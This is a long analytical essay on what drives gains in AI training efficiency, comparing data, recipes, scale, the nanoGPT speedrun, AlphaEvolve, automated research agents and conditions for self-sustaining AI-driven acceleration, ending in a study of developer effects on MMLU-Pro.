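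The author's best guess of about tenfold a year (2 to 50) is therefore a personal judgement based on weak evidence. It is well above the 2.1-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues' total implies, though their figure covers only pre-training in earlier years. The author is not sure that gains from scale explain the whole difference. Those gains don't easily explain, for example, why models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation, and the author thinks better data is the more likely reason.

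### Large developers gain more from the same idea

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who trained models with 1e16 FLOP throughout this period may have seen only a 20-fold gain from algorithms. Better chips would have helped more, since Moore's law gives about a 32-fold gain in ten years. A developer whose compute budget kept up with the trend saw a 3,360-fold gain. OpenAI and Google had gone well beyond that trend. GPT-3, in 2020, used more than 20 times the compute that the trend reached in 2023. If the curves hold, these companies' gains from the Transformer were even larger.

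Google published the Transformer and DeepMind published the Chinchilla rule, so anybody could use them, and secrecy does not explain this difference. The advantage went to developers who could pay for large runs. Rivals with similar budgets got the same benefit, so it did not put one large developer ahead of another.

Larger training runs also help developers find such ideas. A lab limited to runs of 1e19 FLOP would have seen no benefit from the Chinchilla rule and might have dropped it. Conversely, Epoch AI reports that Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but fail at large scale.

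This affects how far limits on computing power could slow progress. Sanderson and colleagues argue that restrictions on chips would not stop progress, because compute-independent techniques would still help, but the gains they measured from these techniques were small and shrank as the model grew. Gundlach and colleagues expect that a cap on computation would substantially slow algorithmic progress if most gains depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* considers the reverse policy, restricting research on algorithms while budgets keep growing, and finds moderate evidence that it would fail because developers would keep getting more out of the techniques they already had.

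## Public training recipes and data sets from 2019 to 2025

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same web text, so they could not measure any benefit from better data. But developers changed their training text greatly over those years. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, whereas a developer today can download text that researchers have carefully filtered from scrapes of the whole web.

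### The case that most progress comes from data

Forecasters often divide AI progress into gains from more computation and "algorithmic progress", which covers everything else. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that this label is misleading because much of the progress it covers comes from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also acknowledges that the term is probably a misnomer.

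Millidge's main examples are two open models, Meta's Llama 2 and Alibaba's later Qwen3. He considers their architecture and training setup practically identical, yet Qwen3 performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on ordinary web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic maths, code and multiple-choice questions, which are much closer to what the tests measure. Millidge compares the improvement to the Flynn effect, the rise in human IQ scores over the generations. He suspects that Llama 2 still contains more information about obscure forum posts from 2008, which nobody tests for.

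The example doesn't isolate the effect of data quality, because Qwen3's training set was also bigger, and training on more tokens takes more computation. Millidge admitted that he was arguing from experience, without detailed evidence. He proposed settling the matter by training models with an old recipe and a new one, each on an old data set and a new one, using the same computation, to see whether changing the recipe or the data helps more.

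### Seven recipes and seven data sets

In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han published a very similar experiment on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published training recipe and one public data set. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a model whose developers released everything needed to reproduce it. The first data set, OpenWebText, is close to what GPT-2 trained on and contains about 9 billion tokens from pages that got enough upvotes on Reddit. For the last, UltraFineWeb, researchers trained a classifier to predict which pages would make a model better.

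The experiment had three stages:

1. Patel and Han trained models from scratch with five budgets between 1e17 and 1e19 FLOP. At each budget they tried models of different sizes, since a bigger model leaves less computation for text, and found the best size for each combination of recipe and data.
2. They scored the models on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple choice.
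3. They plotted the scores against computation and used the curves to estimate how much computation each new recipe or data set saved.

The compute-equivalent gain, read off the curves, is the budget at which the reference recipe or data set reached a given score, divided by the smallest budget at which the newer one reached the same score. At 1e19 FLOP, the gain from 2019 to 2025 was 3.7 for recipes and 12.0 for data. The 2025 recipe therefore needed about 2.7e18 FLOP to match the score that the 2019 recipe reached at 1e19, and the 2025 data set needed about 8.3e17 to match the 2019 data set.

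Using logarithms to compare the two factors, as with the Transformer's share earlier, data accounts for about two-thirds of the gain.

### Whether the two gains add up

A new recipe might help only with a particular kind of data, in which case it would make little sense to give each a separate share of the credit. Patel and Han checked this by training all 49 combinations at 3.16e18 FLOP and fitting the formula

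score = average + effect of recipe + effect of data

The separate effects of recipe and data set, added together, explained 88% of the variance in the scores. The other 12% includes any interaction between the two, as well as noise, because each combination was trained only once. So a good recipe mostly added about the same number of points whichever data set was used.

The savings in computation don't combine as neatly. Multiplying 3.7 by 12.0 gives 44, but when Patel and Han changed both recipe and data, they measured a gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only about 15 times over six years. This may be because the same number of points can be worth different amounts of computation. Suppose a recipe always adds 2 points. If a tenfold increase in computation adds 4 points with the old data, the recipe is worth 10^(2/4), or about 3.2 times the computation. If a tenfold increase adds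 8 points with the new data, the recipe is worth only 10^(2/8), or about 1.8 times. A developer who already has the better data may therefore save much less than a factor of 3.7 by adopting the better recipe, and one who already has the better recipe may save much less than a factor of 12.0 by adopting the better data.

### What the experiment could not measure

The largest run used about 1e19 FLOP, and GPT-3 took about 30,000 times as much computation. By the Chinchilla rule, 1e19 FLOP is enough to train a model with about 290 million parameters on 5.8 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText had enough text to avoid repetition. The gain from data therefore mostly reflects which pages people selected, and having more pages contributed little or nothing. By contrast, training a model on as much text as GPT-3 would have taken about 33 passes through OpenWebText.

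The result also depends on the tests. The Pile, a data set with 22 sources that include patents, legal opinions, scientific papers and computer code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText on multiple-choice questions in plain English, for which much of that material is of little use. Patel and Han expect the Pile to overtake OpenWebText in larger runs because it contains more text, and they think quite different data would do well on programming tests.

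The researchers had limited time to tune each recipe and concentrated on the learning rate. They tested it at a few model sizes and used the results to estimate the best values for other sizes. For OLMo-2, they could use settings that its developers had published for small models. They believe the uncertainty in the recipe gains is larger than their error bars indicate. The NeoX recipe did worse than GPT-2's at 1e19 FLOP but better at every smaller compute budget. This reversal may be noise in the tests.

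The experiment's design also excluded some improvements. All models used GPT-2's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so the results do not include gains from better tokenizers. Llama 3's recipe includes a change that improves efficiency when running a finished model, but not during training. The experiment also did not cover data written by experts or other models. Most of the data sets were different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

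Patel and Han's most important caveat is that many well-known changes to the recipe, such as mixture of experts, FlashAttention and better placement of normalisation, serve mainly to make larger runs possible. As models, texts and clusters of chips grow, training tends to break down because updates become unstable, memory runs out or communication between chips takes too long. A run of 1e19 FLOP hardly has these problems, so solving them brings little benefit at that scale. For a leading developer, the alternative to a modern recipe might be a training run that fails, and a compute-equivalent gain cannot measure that difference.

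### Why selection may matter less in large models

A small model has limited capacity, so every page of spam in its training data displaces something useful. Patel and Han suggest that a large model, which has capacity to spare, may learn from nearly anything that contains some useful information.

Strict filtering also forces larger training runs to repeat more data. If a run needs 10 trillion tokens and the filter leaves only 1 trillion, the model has to be trained on the same text ten times. Patel and Han report that dozens of repetitions give worse results than a larger data set of lower average quality. Leading developers need especially large amounts of text because they train models on up to 100 times as much as the Chinchilla rule recommends. The resulting models are smaller and cheaper to run, both for customers and in reinforcement learning.

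If this is right, the gain of 12.0 would shrink in larger runs, while the gain from recipes might grow. The experiment can't confirm either trend, because its largest budget is only 100 times its smallest. It supports Millidge's view for small models trained on web pages, but his claim was about the leading models and the specialised data that companies buy for them, and nobody has tested that claim in this way.

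The experiment also covered only pre-training. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company mainly measures pre-training progress by how well a model predicts text it has not seen. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, differ little by this measure. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning models. The published values may not be strictly comparable, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between the two models. But if he is right, better web pages and better pre-training recipes do not explain most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

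### Byrnes's five kinds of progress

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks that people use "algorithmic progress" for at least five different things. He has never trained a language model himself and revised the post heavily in February 2026 after readers criticised it. His categories are:

1. **Changes to the learning algorithm**, such as a new architecture or optimiser. He considers the Transformer very important but guesses that everything since 2018, apart from the Chinchilla correction, adds up to less than a tenfold gain. This allows up to 3 for mixture of experts, 1.5 for the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested and 2 for tricks they left out.
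2. **Methods for handling long texts.** The original Transformer needs too much memory for these to be practical. Byrnes does not know how to put a number on the improvement.
3. **Optimisation for particular hardware**, such as faster code or arithmetic with fewer digits. He thinks this might make a careless first version 20 times faster, but the gains must run out because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip.
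4. **Better data**, including text by paid experts, text generated by stronger models and better filtering.
5. **Changes that add abilities**, such as reinforcement learning, image input and tools. He doesn't think efficiency is a useful measure for these.

The third category is easy to count twice. Suppose a lab buys more chips and the share of chip capacity it can use drops from 60% to 40%. If its engineers bring the share back to 60%, they have made training 1.5 times faster. But multiplying this gain by the increase in chips overstates the total speedup, because the engineers only reversed a loss that the extra chips caused. Byrnes suspects this double counting partly explains a much higher estimate from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

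One dispute in the comments shows how hard it is to separate the effects of data and algorithms after the fact. A reader pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the computation. The reader saw this as a large gain that did not come from distillation or from data designed for the test. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. Either explanation could be right, since nobody has used Gopher's recipe to train a model on the other models' data. Patel and Han's experiment is valuable because it makes this kind of swap.

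Another reader objected to separating data from training methods, because reinforcement learning achieves nothing without both practice problems and a method for training on them. Patel makes a related point in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole*, describing reinforcement learning as a way of generating data, since the model learns from its own successful attempts. On this view, much of R1-Zero's improvement would count as data progress, although DeepSeek's contribution was a training procedure.

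### GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes tested his categories on nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's chips for a week, for about $43,000. Karpathy reported in a January 2026 post, quoted by Simon Willison (2026), that nanochat could beat GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests after three hours on a single machine with eight chips, for about $73. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

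Byrnes suggests that the factor of 600 might break down as follows:

- 8 for better data
- 6 for cheaper hardware
- 5 for better learning algorithms
- 2.5 for optimisation

He chose these guesses to fit the total, so their multiplying to 600 is not evidence for them. Data is the largest single factor, but excluding hardware gains, it accounts for slightly less than half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, compared with two-thirds in Patel and Han's experiment. Nanochat trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and the tests measure knowledge and reasoning. A model that had to predict ordinary web text might have benefited less.

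### A contest with the data held fixed

The nanoGPT speedrun shows how much people can gain from improvements other than scale. It is a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a set prediction error on web text as fast as possible. Everyone uses the same data and the same kind of machine, with eight H100 chips, so the whole speedup comes from the recipe and the code.

The first version took 45 minutes. According to METR (2026), 36 contributors had submitted 77 record-breaking versions by March 2026 and cut the time to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In May, *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reported a record of 81.2 seconds. People did nearly all of this work, and the official history partly credits an AI agent for only four of the 77 records.

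With help from an AI model, METR sorted the records by where their ideas came from. Techniques taken directly from papers or software libraries produced a 6.7-fold speedup, techniques that contributors had modified substantially produced another 3.0-fold, and ideas invented in the contest produced another 1.6-fold. Fairly simple changes together account for about 21-fold of the total, which leaves only about 1.5-fold for deeper ideas. In one simple change, a contributor gained 30% by switching to a newly released attention library.

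New ideas became more common as the contest went on. Only one of the first 20 records relied on one, compared with a third of the later records. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the record stayed near three minutes for the first half of 2025, although contributors had already applied a long list of published techniques. It then fell by another 20%, and many of the changes responsible had not appeared anywhere else. Progress has also become expensive. METR (2026) estimated in July that each further 1% improvement costs very roughly $2,500 of human labour.

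The table compares the three sources. Each number is the factor by which the cost fell.

| Source | Measure of cost | Data | Algorithms and code | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, 2019 to 2025 | FLOP to reach a test score | 12.0 | 3.7 | Not counted |
| Byrnes's guess for nanochat, 2019 to 2026 | Dollars to match GPT-2 | 8 | 12.5 | 6 |
| Speedrun, 2024 to March 2026 | Minutes to reach a set prediction error | Fixed | 31 | Fixed |

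The speedrun's 31-fold gain in under two years is not directly comparable to the 3.7-fold gain that Patel and Han found over six. Patel and Han counted only savings in FLOP, and they used recipes that their developers had designed for general use. The speedrun's gain also includes faster code, and its contestants tune everything for one small model on one kind of machine, so some of their tricks may be useless elsewhere.

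Muon, an optimiser invented for the NanoGPT speedrun, was later used to train large Chinese models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, and Karpathy took many of nanochat's recent improvements from the contest. The speedrun is therefore good evidence that the published recipes of 2019 to 2025 left a lot of efficiency unused. The amount is uncertain, because the list of records doesn't include failed attempts and the gains may not carry over to larger models. METR cites estimates that, since the original GPT-2, training time on the same hardware has improved 707-fold and cost about 75-fold.

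### Selection as a hand-designed technique

By the strict definition, none of the 12-fold gain comes from scale alone, because people selected different text for the newer data sets. The gain doesn't come from an algorithm in the usual sense either, since a developer can change the data set without changing the training code.

Part of the work of selecting training data is now automatic. OpenWebText relied on the votes of Reddit users, while UltraFineWeb used a classifier to judge pages. People no longer had to rate each page, but they still decided what counted as an improvement. As with prompt search, a program can select the data once someone has defined a score, but any flaws in the score affect the selection. A data set chosen because it raises results on multiple-choice tests may be worse for other purposes, as the Pile's poor results suggest.

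The specialised data in Millidge's argument takes far more human work to produce. In 2025 he put the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, at around $1 billion each, and thought most of it came from large AI labs. Doctors and people with PhDs write questions and worked answers, and programmers build copies of websites such as Airbnb for models to practise on. Millidge compares this to earlier expert systems, for which researchers interviewed specialists and turned their knowledge into rules. Developers have largely followed Sutton's advice to stop building such knowledge into programs, but they now pay experts to put it into the training data.

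A forecaster should therefore not assume that the gain from better data will continue just because computation keeps growing. Patel and Han note that selecting from a fixed archive can help only so much, and they did not test whether synthetic text can extend the supply. They also relay a reason for optimism from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who notes that AI systems could find many of the kinds of data improvements made so far by experiment. A system could train small models on different selections of text and keep the selection that gives the best score. But if some text helps large models and hurts small ones, this search would sometimes choose the wrong data, and checking its choices would require large, expensive training runs.

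## Training improvements found by models

Models already search for better training code, much as Greenblatt thinks they could search for better data. A developer decides how to measure improvement and writes a test, a model proposes changes to a program, and software keeps the changes that score best, so nobody has to think of the improvement themselves. The published gains range from a 1% cut in Gemini's training time to a 52-fold speedup on a small test, mostly because the researchers measured different things.

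### How AlphaEvolve searches for better code

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by a process modelled on evolution. The user supplies a description of the problem, a working program with marks around the parts that may change, and an evaluation function that runs the program and returns a score. The starting program can be very crude. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a loop that goes like this:

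1. The software picks a program from a database of earlier attempts and puts it in a prompt, together with some other attempts and their scores.
2. A language model proposes a change, usually by quoting a block of the old code and writing its replacement.
3. The evaluation function runs the changed program and scores it. It can begin with small, cheap tests and go no further if the program does badly on them.
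4. The new program goes into the database with its score, and the loop starts again.

AlphaEvolve's database keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones, because a weaker program may contain an idea that is useful later. GEPA searches for prompts in a similar way, but AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines of code.

AlphaEvolve's search works better with better models. Its first version used Gemini 2.0 Flash to make many quick suggestions and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro to make occasional better ones. It needs only thousands of suggestions, while FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, used small models, needed millions and got no benefit from larger models. Stronger models helped only after the researchers redesigned the loop with longer prompts and more feedback.

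AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. A method from 1969 needs 49, and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. AlphaEvolve found the new method by making a series of 15 changes to a program that searches for such methods, including changes to its optimiser and loss function. For some other matrix sizes, it did better when the researchers added a few of their own ideas to the starting program.

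### A faster kernel and a 1% saving

DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to improve the code that trains Gemini. One important kernel, a small program that carries out a frequently used calculation on a chip, multiplies large matrices by dividing them into smaller pieces. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide them, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

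A kernel that runs 23% faster can shorten the whole training run by only 1% because the kernel is a small part of the run. The faster kernel takes 1/1.23, or 81%, of its original time, which saves 19%. If that saving is 1% of the whole run, the kernel originally took up about 5% of it. Even cutting the kernel's time to zero would have saved only that 5%.

AlphaEvolve sped up an implementation of FlashAttention by as much as 32.5%. The time it saves engineers may matter more than the speedup, since DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

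Google Cloud now offers AlphaEvolve to businesses and still quotes the 23% and 1% figures. It also says that a scheduling method found by AlphaEvolve recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. Feedbagel's *AlphaEvolve*, a summary of a post by the AlphaEvolve team, describes the system as core infrastructure at Google. The team used it to design part of a circuit for Google's next AI chips. They also used it to find rules for managing a cache, which took two days instead of the months people had previously needed.

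The loop is not hard to copy. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports that its open-source version matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Writing a good evaluation function can be much harder. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead it to valid solutions. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how engineers who applied it to encryption software also began by writing instructions, a code example and an evaluator.

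### What Anthropic's 52-fold speedup measures

Anthropic gives every new model the same programming test. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives these results:

| Who did the work | Speedup over the starting code |
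|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | About 3 times |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | About 52 times |
| A skilled person, in four to eight hours | About 4 times |

Comparing the two models is informative because the task stayed the same. The comparison with people is less informative because the person had at most a working day, whereas contributors to the nanoGPT speedrun kept finding improvements for nearly two years.

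A leading developer could not expect to train its next model 52 times faster. Anthropic warns that the speedup in its test depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and should not be read as a real-world training speedup. Code that wastes most of a machine's capacity is easy to speed up, but if a developer's code already uses half the capacity of its chips, further optimisation can at most double the speed. The test also seems to use a machine with ordinary processors instead of AI chips, which is how Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes Anthropic's internal evaluation of automated AI research. Such a test can't include the difficulty of coordinating thousands of chips.

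Even a real 52-fold speedup would shorten training only slightly if it applied to just one small part of the run. For example, Gemini's kernel took up about 5% of the run, so making it 52 times faster would have shortened the run by about 5%.

The test also measures time, whereas a compute-equivalent gain measures FLOP. A program that does the same calculations in less time uses the same number of FLOP, so its compute-equivalent gain is 1. Developers care about time and money too, but a model that makes training code run faster has not necessarily found a better way to learn.

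### Agents that run their own training experiments

In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026), an agent repeatedly edits the training code of a small Transformer, runs it and checks the result against a fixed target for prediction error or efficiency. Karpathy designed the loop and chose the target, and the agent decides what to try. Each run is short, so the agent can test many changes even if many fail.

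The nanoGPT speedrun is the same kind of task, with a long history of human results for comparison. Agents contributed to only four of its records up to spring 2026, but they have also been tested more extensively. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 18 models 153 times on a version of the contest focused on the optimiser, with runs of up to eight days on eight chips. A survey of such experiments by Kirgis and colleagues includes a Prime Intellect search over nanoGPT settings in which agents beat the company's human baseline.

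Such a baseline is a poor measure of cost, since agents can spend a great deal on experiments. METR has therefore proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon. Researchers plot the improvement people achieve at each budget, then do the same for agents. If agents make the early gains more cheaply but then slow down, the curves cross at the budget above which people achieve more for the same money. METR includes spending on tokens, experiments and wages in these budgets.

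The measure applies to agents working alone. METR has sketched a third, hypothetical curve for people who decide when to use an agent. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* points out that this is closer to how researchers work.

Anthropic gave teams of agents a less restricted task, which was to find out how a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A method scored 0% if the strong model did only as well as its weak supervisor, and 100% if it did as well as a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computation. They proposed the hypotheses and designed all the experiments themselves.

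This is closer to inventing a training method than speeding up code is, although people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method worked well at the scale where they could test it, but Anthropic acknowledges that the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size the company sells.

### Learning rules that nobody wrote

AlphaEvolve and autoresearch produce code that a person can read. An older approach is to train a neural network to act as the learning rule.

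In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025, Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used training to find a reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, people wrote the formula that turns rewards into changes to the model. Oh and colleagues replaced a formula of this kind with a second network, which takes an agent's actions, predictions and rewards as input and sets targets for the agent to learn from. An outer round of training adjusts this network so that agents trained with it earn more reward.

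The rule this process produced beat the best human-written rules on 57 Atari games, and it also worked on games not used to discover it. More varied training environments produced a better rule, so scale helped. The researchers still designed the two levels of training and decided which inputs the second network received. They tested the rule on games, where the score is a much cleaner reward than most language tasks provide.

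Learned optimisers apply the same idea to updating a network's weights. In *VeLO* (2022), Luke Metz and colleagues at Google trained a small network to take gradients and other signals as input and output the weight updates. They trained it on a wide range of small tasks, using about 4,000 TPU-months of computation (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips). VeLO was meant to work without the learning-rate tuning that ordinary optimisers need. But it performed less well on models with more than about 500 million parameters and on training runs longer than those it had learned from, where a better optimiser would be most useful.

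In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO independently and found that it did need some tuning for each problem and reduced training error no faster than competing optimisers. The published recipes for leading language models still rely on rules that people wrote, such as GRPO and the speedrun's optimiser, Muon.

### Research questions without a score

All these systems need a numerical score to optimize. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions that had no such score. Both came from papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data no longer resemble the data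 a model was built for.

Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness, with six days, $3,000 for the model's own use and additional money for chips. The original authors then reviewed the two resulting papers as they would any conference submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, they gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help. The researchers also recognised several of the agents' initial hypotheses as close to their own first attempts. But the agents were poor at deciding what to do next. They tested good ideas on small artificial or hand-picked data sets, got weak results and dropped the ideas. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other had rejected six approaches within 14 hours, with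 more than 100 hours left, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work.

The agents also had access to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human experts found. Across about 15 rounds of revision, the agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

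Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the harness had caused the problems. This agent found a more realistic data set but otherwise made most of the same mistakes. It spent the entire $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had only a few hundred dollars left when it began writing.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Some of the study's leaders disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. The task required a paper and did not allow the agents to report failure, which may have pushed them towards negative results. Neither question was about making training more efficient. The study is good evidence that these agents lacked research judgement on open questions in mid-2026, but it does not show how much of a lab's progress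 depends on such questions.

Anthropic's own data on judgement are more favourable, but the results depend on how good the researcher's choice was. The company took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone in an unhelpful direction and asked models what they would have done instead. A Claude model that could see how the session ended rated Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. On another 127 moments, when the researcher's choice was strong, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

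### Improvements that a quick score would miss

A search can find a better learning rate or a faster kernel because each attempt takes little compute to test. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) expect AI to help more with this kind of work than with new architectures, which take a lot of compute to test.

The Chinchilla rule brings no gain at 1e19 FLOP but a clear one at 1e22, where each test takes a thousand times as much compute. Testing a thousand ideas at the smaller size would take 1e22 FLOP in total, about 3% of what OpenAI used to train GPT-3. That is feasible, but the Chinchilla rule would appear useless. Testing them all at the larger size would take 1e25 FLOP, about 30 times as much as training GPT-3.

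AlphaEvolve's practice of starting with small tests saves compute on bad ideas, but it would also eliminate any technique that gives no benefit at small scale. A more careful search could test each idea at several model sizes and extrapolate, as Gundlach and colleagues did for the Transformer. That takes more compute per idea, and extrapolating so far from small models gives very uncertain results.

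An automated search could have recognized the Transformer with a quick test, since it already beat the LSTM in very small models. Proposing it would have been harder, because small edits to an LSTM, each of which had to improve the score, might never have led to it. AlphaEvolve can make large changes, but it is unknown whether a search like this can find an architecture that different from its starting point.

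Anthropic argues that this may not matter much, because ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart and most progress consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest otherwise for pre-training up to 2023, since they attribute most of the efficiency gain to the Transformer alone. Both views could be right, because labs may spend most working days on small repairs even if a few ideas account for most of the gain. Those ideas would also help far less without the repairs that allow larger runs.

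### Whether the improvements build on each other

If models find improvements that lead to better models, progress could speed up by itself. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that AI progress keeps getting faster even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stop growing. Their condition for it is

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second factor, e, is the proportional increase in research productivity from a model that scores one point higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The third, c, is the number of index points a model gains for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency.

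The researchers assume that efficiency and research effort each triple every year, so r is 1. They estimate from past models that c is 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The condition therefore holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

The estimate of e starts from a survey in which Anthropic's staff thought they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

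The researchers emphasise that this calculation is rough. The survey concerned a different model from the one used for the index, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain was twofold, e falls to about 4%. The threshold is also uncertain. The Epoch AI newsletter's guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year, which would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, so the same 9% would be enough. However, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is growing faster than threefold a year, r is smaller and the threshold is higher. Cunningham and colleagues also expect e to rise as models improve, so even if an acceleration has not started yet, it could start soon.

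Faster coding does not translate directly into faster progress. Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Thomas Kwa of METR argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled the productivity of individual researchers there. Yet in September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained twofold acceleration. Both can be true if other parts of the work limit progress. Anthropic has said that people now struggle to review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Experiments also need chips, and according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, about 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went into experiments and other work outside the final training runs.

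Progress could also come in spurts. Suppose that training involves two necessary processes and that their costs add up, so that

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If they start out equal and AI improves only the second, overall efficiency can at most double, however good the second process becomes. Gemini's kernel ran into a much lower limit of the same kind.

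Techniques that need large training runs would impose another limit. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, a model's capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where T is training computation. With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing, because there isn't enough computation to use the better algorithms. Automated research would then stall unless somebody bought more chips.

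The researchers suggest, however, that developers may have found so many techniques that work best in large runs because their budgets kept growing, which made such techniques worth looking for. If budgets stopped growing, people and models might look for improvements that help at a fixed size. The historical evidence can't show how many of those they would find.

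## Whether leading labs have techniques that others lack

Leading labs now keep most of their training methods secret, so if Anthropic or OpenAI finds a better one through automated experiments, rivals may never learn of it. Outsiders can't list a lab's techniques, but they can check whether its models score higher than expected for the amount of computation used to train them.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released from October 2022 to March 2025 in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They found that some developers get far better performance than others from the same amount of computation, mostly in small models. They attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models of the time to computation. Both findings are weaker than they look, the second largely because it relies on a doubtful estimate for one model.

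### From a test score to a compute factor

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU, adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. Mertens and colleagues fitted this formula:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + β log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

Here y is the score as a fraction and C is the training computation, estimated at six FLOP per parameter per token. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50%, 1 at 73% and 2 at 88%. Models released in the same period share one of three period effects, and models from the same developer share a developer effect. The model effect is whatever the other terms don't explain.

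The fitted value of β is 0.789, so ten times the computation adds 0.789 to the log-odds. That would take a model from 50% to 69%.

Any of the effects can be restated as a multiple of computation. Suppose an effect adds δ to the log-odds. The factor M by which a developer would have to multiply its computation to get the same increase satisfies β log₁₀(M) = δ, which gives

M = 10^(δ/β)

The effect for the last period, which began in July 2024, is 0.692 relative to the first, which ended in September 2023. So M is 10^(0.692/0.789), or about 7.5. Any developer needed about 7.5 times less computation to reach a given score in the last period than in the first. Oddly, the effect for the middle period is 0.702, which means that all of this shared progress had happened by the middle period.

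### How large the developer effects are

The next table gives the effect of each of the ten developers relative to a group of small developers, along with its standard error and the compute factor that follows from it.

| Developer | Effect | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.41 | 0.07 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.41 | 0.09 | 60 |
| 01.AI | 1.07 | 0.16 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.89 | 0.75 | 13 |
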